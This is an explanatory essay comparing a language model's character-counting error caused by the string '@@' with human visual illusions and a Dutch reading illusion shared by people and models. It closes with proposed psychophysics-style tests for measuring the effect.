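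Proofs that features will survive a change of wording are possible for single layers but not yet for whole language models, and they can be weak. After Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in network to be more reliable, they could guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of its top 20 features. Their results concern stand-in networks, not circuits. Some of the instability also comes from the language model itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-word replacements.

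For Haiku too, the systematic test could reveal failures but not rule out others, because it covered only a small share of the possible two-character strings, and only in one passage.

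## How the effect compares with human visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels between Haiku's mistake and human optical illusions suggestive, though they say they are "not claiming any direct analogy". They argue that in both cases, something in the surroundings changes an estimate because of what the system has learned about that cue. How well this description fits depends partly on what causes the human illusions, which researchers still dispute. Knowing which attention heads `@@` distracts would not show whether the model's mistake resembles the human ones.

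### The human illusions

Gurnee and colleagues name four illusions:

- **Müller-Lyer:** two equal lines have short fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outward looks longer than the one whose fins fold back like arrowheads.
- **Ponzo:** two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines that resemble railroad tracks. The bar nearer the narrow end looks longer.
- **Sander:** a line divides a parallelogram into a larger and a smaller one. Their diagonals are equal, but the diagonal of the larger one looks longer.
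- **Checker shadow:** two squares of a checkerboard are the same gray on the page, but the one that lies in a painted shadow looks lighter.

The checker shadow concerns brightness, so it is further from character counting than the three illusions of length.

To measure an illusion of length, researchers adjust the length of one line until the viewer is equally likely to call either line longer, which is called the point of subjective equality. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes a 1992 experiment by Suzuki and Arashida in which one line of the Müller-Lyer figure had to be 1.28 times as long as the other before they looked equal. For the Ponzo figure, the ratio was 1.07. Blindfolded people who traced raised versions with a finger made similar errors, with ratios of 1.3 for the Müller-Lyer figure and 1.12 for the Ponzo.

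### Rules that work in ordinary scenes

When an object moves twice as far away, the width of its image on the retina halves, but the object doesn't look half as wide. The visual system compensates for distance, roughly according to the rule

perceived size = image size × assumed distance.

When two lines produce equal images on the retina, the farther one must be longer, so the visual system enlarges it. Gregory (1963) called this constancy scaling and proposed that certain drawings trigger it inappropriately. Outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, while arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. If scaling were complete, a length ratio of 1.28 would mean that the visual system treats one line as 28% farther away.

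People generally see these figures as flat, which is a problem for the theory. Gregory answered that cues such as converging lines can set the scaling directly, even when the viewer sees no depth. For example, a straight line drawn across a corner of a wire-frame cube looks slightly bent. The cube seems to flip between two positions in depth, but the line looks bent the same way in both. Gregory regarded this evidence as only suggestive.

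`@@` could distract the counting heads in layer 0 even if later layers correctly identified the passage as prose, so a visual cue that works directly is a good parallel.

Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image-source relationships*, tested a more general version of the idea that the illusion comes from a useful rule. They searched photographs of natural scenes, with a laser-measured distance for every pixel, for places that matched the Müller-Lyer figure, then checked the length of the real object at each place. The objects that matched the longer-looking line tended to be longer. According to Amir and Firestone, adding scenes with buildings did not change this tendency.

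In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Müller-Lyer illusion*, Howe and Purves agreed with Gregory that past experience was the right place to look for an explanation, but thought that corners contribute "little if anything" to the effect.

Researchers could run a similar analysis on text. For each of the 180 strings tested on Haiku, they could collect lines that contain the string and compare how well counting from the previous newline and counting from the string predict where the line ends. If Haiku is misapplying a useful rule, counting from the string should work best for `@@` and the other disruptive strings.

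The "conflicting cues" theory may explain the Müller-Lyer illusion without a rule about distance. According to this theory, people can't fully separate the line from the figure around it, so they judge a compromise between the two lengths. If a 10-centimeter line were part of a 14-centimeter figure, and the figure had a 20% influence on the judgment, the line would look 10.8 centimeters long.

*Testing day* (Mundy, 2014) found some support for this theory in an experiment with 306 people. Some spent five minutes looking at patterns with both large-scale and small-scale features. Those who reported the large-scale features then experienced a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion than a control group, while those who reported the small-scale features experienced a weaker one. The compromise resembles what might happen in Haiku if a head divides its attention between the newline and `@@` and blends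 two lengths.

### Whether people learn the rules

Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1968), in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception*, argued that people learn such rules from their surroundings. In their study, 1,878 people in the United States and 14 places outside Europe judged which of two lines was longer in a series of drawings. The European and American groups were more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer and Sander illusions. Segall and colleagues thought this could be because those groups lived in a "carpentered world" of rectangular rooms and buildings, or because they had more experience with pictures.

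The Western groups were more susceptible to some illusions, but many of the non-Western groups made larger errors with a figure in which a vertical line looks longer than an equal horizontal one. Segall and colleagues placed the most weight on this reversal, which would be hard to explain if some groups had simply been less careful or misunderstood the questions.

Amir and Firestone argue that culture almost certainly does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion. They point out that it works with semicircles or dots in place of straight lines, and that people blind from birth experience it by touch. Guppies raised in a tank with only gravel and plants make the same mistake. In a study in India, nine children born with cataracts took a test soon after surgery gave them clear sight, and all nine saw the illusion in every version.

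Gregory had reported that a man who regained his sight after fifty years was largely unaffected by such illusions. The results from the nine children are stronger evidence because they agree with one another, while Gregory's report covers a single case.

Amir and Firestone also question the cross-cultural data. Gold miners near Johannesburg were among the least susceptible groups, despite working in a man-made environment. Segall's team excluded people who gave suspicious patterns of answers, including more than half the participants in some groups. If everyone had been included, the Zulu group would have been closer to the Western ones. Segall and colleagues say that analyzing all 1,878 people gave substantially the same results. Both could be true, because the Zulu results could shift without removing the overall difference between groups.

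Researchers still disagree about whether experience causes the Müller-Lyer illusion. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compares city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. It reports profound differences in how these groups see several illusions, including one in which parallel lines between rows of offset tiles seem to slope. Experience might therefore change how some illusions look without being the original cause of the Müller-Lyer illusion.

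Haiku's weights were random before training, so training must have produced its response to `@@`. But the response could be a side effect of learning something else, rather than the result of learning that `@@` is a useful place to start counting.

An artificial vision system shows how such a side effect can arise. Zeman, Obst and colleagues (2013), in *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, trained a simplified model of the brain's visual system to sort lines into short and long, a task that had nothing to do with buildings or distance. The model was more than 90% accurate but misjudged Müller-Lyer figures in the same direction as people do.

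If the human illusion has a similar origin, it would not meet the earlier definition of an illusion, which requires a cue that the system has learned to use elsewhere. That definition fits the explanation Gurnee and colleagues suggest for `@@`, but it is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "illusion".

### Similarities and differences

| | Müller-Lyer illusion in people | `@@` in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
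| Misleading cue | Fins at the ends of a line | A symbol from code in ordinary text |
| Where the cue may be useful | Scenes with depth | Git diffs |
| Mistake | One of two equal lines looks longer | The longer of two texts can seem shorter, and the model misses a line break |
| Does a stronger cue cause a larger error? | Yes | Unknown |
| Does the error persist when the system has the correct information? | Yes | Unknown |
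| Does the cue shift the estimate or only disrupt it? | It shifts it | Probably shifts it in direct comparisons; unknown for line breaks |
| Does the system experience anything? | Yes, people say that one line looks longer | Unknown |

*Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that sharper fin angles cause larger errors both in people and in the vision model that Zeman and colleagues used. This match across angles is better evidence of a shared cause than a single error in the same direction. Nobody has reported a similar measurement for `@@`.

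Human visual illusions also persist after people learn the truth. Someone can measure the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, know that they are equal and still see one as longer. Amir and Firestone describe how the philosopher Jerry Fodor used this fact to argue that vision works partly in isolation from beliefs. A correct answer doesn't prove that the illusion has gone because, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted, people can learn to distrust their impression and answer correctly while the lines still look unequal.

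The account of Haiku's counting heads leads to a similar prediction. In layer 0, where attention can't depend on what a passage means, any distraction should persist even if a sentence at the start of the prompt explains that the at signs are meaningless. Heads in later layers and the components that choose the final answer could use the explanation.

The experiments don't show whether Haiku experiences anything when it misjudges a length. Researchers can study an illusion without settling this question, as they do with animals. In the guppy experiment, the fish first learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. They then chose between two equal Müller-Lyer lines, and picked the one that looks longer to people. Control tests ruled out a preference for the arrowheads or for whichever figure took up more space.

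The comparison of two texts in Haiku has a similar design. It can show that Haiku consistently misjudges length, but not whether a text seems shorter to Haiku the way a line looks shorter to a person.

### Counting or seeing

Haiku's task is to count characters in text, which seems very different from seeing. A short nearby line and a long distant one can produce the same image on the retina, so the visual system has to infer which is present. Counting characters doesn't involve this ambiguity, because once a starting point is fixed, the token lengths add up to one total, which an ordinary computer program could find without error.

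However, Haiku has to infer where to start, so `@@` could lead it to measure the wrong stretch of text accurately. That would be more like misreading a question than misjudging a length. The conflicting-cues theory makes this distinction less clear, because it suggests that people who see the Müller-Lyer illusion are also partly measuring the wrong thing.

Gurnee and colleagues think of a language model's early layers as a kind of perception. They argue that these layers extract basic properties of the input for the rest of the model to use, much as the early layers of a vision model detect edges and curves. On this view, an error in a character count could be perceptual even though the input is text.

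Illusions of number may be a closer comparison than illusions of length. When people see a group of dots too briefly to count them, they tend to report fewer dots if thin lines join some of them into pairs. The visual system seems to treat a joined pair partly as one object. People who had time to count the dots could avoid the mistake.

Haiku also estimates a total without counting items one by one, and its tokenizer joins characters into larger units. Forty characters could form five tokens of eight characters or ten tokens of four. The counting heads' initial estimates use an average of four characters per token, so they would be 20 and 40. The heads then correct for the actual token lengths. If this correction were incomplete, Haiku would estimate fewer characters for the text with longer tokens, just as people estimate fewer dots when the dots are joined. Researchers could test this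 by using Haiku's existing probes to compare lines with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens.

This possible error comes from grouping characters, while `@@` may change where the count starts. The joined dots would therefore closely match an illusion that nobody has yet looked for in Haiku, but not the one that `@@` causes.

Haiku also resembles people in representing large numbers less precisely than small ones. People find it about as hard to tell 50 dots from 60 as to tell 10 from 12, because the difficulty depends roughly on the ratio between the two numbers. Haiku's features for high character counts cover wider ranges than those for low counts, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to number representations in biological brains. This suggests that a misleading cue might have a greater effect on long lines, where Haiku's estimate is less precise, but it doesn't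 explain the effect of `@@`.

### An illusion that readers and language models share

Researchers can also look for illusions in written language, where people and models receive the same text. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines short Dutch stories that can seem coherent when they are not. In one story, Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple. The next morning, she "again" ate an apple. The word "again" is wrong, but the earlier mention of an apple can make it seem right.

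In earlier experiments, people read such stories faster when they contained a misleading apple than when they mentioned only pears. In one experiment, people also rated the stories with the apple as more acceptable. These results fit a theory in which "again" prompts readers to search their memory for a matching event, and a partial match can interfere.

Takmaz and colleagues gave the stories to six Dutch-only models and four multilingual ones. They measured each model's surprisal at the word "apple", defined as

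surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word).

A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. For stories about a single character, both groups of models produced the same order:

| What Megan ate | What Megan did not eat | Is "again ate an apple" coherent? | Surprisal at "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yellow apple | A green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| A yellow apple | A green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
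| A yellow pear | A green apple | No | Second highest |
| A yellow pear | A green pear | No | Highest |

The misleading word "apple" lowered the models' surprisal, just as it had sped up human readers. For the two models the researchers compared with eye-tracking data, human readers also tended to look longer at the same part of the sentence when the model's surprisal there was higher.

Simple word repetition could explain some of this result, because language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant. Repetition can't explain all of it, because the second and third stories in the table each mention an apple once, yet surprisal was lower when Megan had eaten it. A version in which Megan only walks past a picture of an apple would show how much of the effect comes from repeating the word.

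Takmaz and colleagues then looked for the attention heads involved in one of the Dutch models. They chose 25 heads whose attention was either more or less widely spread when the misleading apple was present, and blocked the information those heads copied. Surprisal changed in the three stories that mentioned an apple but stayed the same in the story with only pears. Heads that merely copy repeated words could produce the same pattern. Blocking 25 randomly chosen heads would be a useful comparison.

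This illusion may be closer to the effect of `@@` than the Müller-Lyer illusion is. In both cases, the model has to find the right item in earlier text, and a partial match (the wrong apple in the Dutch story, `@@` in the wrapped passage) competes with it. The Dutch study also has data from people and models on the same material, while nobody has shown that people misjudge a line's length because it contains `@@`.

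Models don't share every linguistic illusion with people. Takmaz and colleagues cite mixed results for grammatical illusions, such as when "The key to the cabinets are on the table" seems correct because "cabinets" is plural. They also cite evidence that larger models can be worse than smaller ones at predicting human reading times. A similar mistake in one task is therefore weak evidence that models and people process language in the same way.

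### Tests borrowed from psychophysics

Psychophysics is the study of how measurable changes in a stimulus affect what people perceive. Its standard methods would help show whether `@@` shifts Haiku's estimate of length or only makes it less reliable. Researchers could keep a 40-character text with `@@` in it fixed, compare it with ordinary texts of different lengths, and ask which is shorter. A common way to describe the results is the curve

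P(model chooses the marked text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − m)/s)),

where c is the length of the unmarked text, m is the point of subjective equality, and s shows how gradually the choice changes around that point. A shift in the estimate changes m, while a loss of precision increases s.

The table gives invented examples. Without any effect from `@@`, m is 40 and s is 3. The shift lowers m to 30, and the loss of precision raises s to 12.

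| Length of the unmarked text | No effect | Shifted estimate | Less precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 16% | 22% |
| 35 | 16% | 84% | 40% |
| 45 | 84% | 99% | 60% |

At 35 characters, the unmarked text is shorter. A model with a shifted estimate usually chooses the marked text, which is the wrong answer. A less precise model makes more mistakes than normal but still chooses correctly more often than not at every length. Haiku's consistent switch to the marked text therefore suggests a shift, although researchers would need the whole curve of its choices across lengths to measure its size.

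A mild preference for the marked text could also move the curve. To check for this, researchers could ask which text is longer instead of which is shorter. Haiku should then choose the marked text less often if `@@` makes it seem shorter, but still choose it more often if Haiku merely prefers marked text.

Moving the marker would show what kind of shift it causes. The next table gives how long an unmarked text should be to seem as long as the 40-character marked text. One column assumes a constant ratio of 1.28, as in the human Müller-Lyer experiment.

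| Where `@@` ends | If the model measures from `@@` | If it averages both starting points | If the ratio is always 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character 10 | 30 | 35 | 31 |
| Character 20 | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| Character 30 | 10 | 25 | 31 |

With the marker in the middle, averaging would produce an error only slightly larger than a constant ratio of 1.28 would, so testing only that position could make the effect look misleadingly similar to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Testing several positions would distinguish the two explanations.

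Anthropic's researchers could also vary the strength of the cue inside the model. If `@@` and an ordinary pair of characters are each one token, they could mix the two embeddings:

mixed embedding = (1 − t) × ordinary pair + t × `@@`.

Raising t from 0 to 1 would gradually turn the ordinary pair into `@@`. If the error grew steadily, it would resemble the effect of sharpening the Müller-Lyer fins. If it jumped suddenly, that would suggest that the heads treat the marker as either present or absent. These mixtures don't correspond to any real text, so the results would need support from experiments with ordinary strings.

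Researchers could test whether the error persists by telling the model that pairs of at signs in the passage are meaningless typing mistakes. They should describe the symbol in words, since printing `@@` in the instruction would add another marker. An equally long but irrelevant instruction would show whether the extra text itself has an effect.

They should then check both the model's answer and its internal estimate. If the answer became correct but the probes still showed the wrong length, Haiku would resemble a person who has learned that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal but still sees them as unequal. If the estimate also became correct, the instruction would have removed the error itself, which knowing the true lengths does not do for people.
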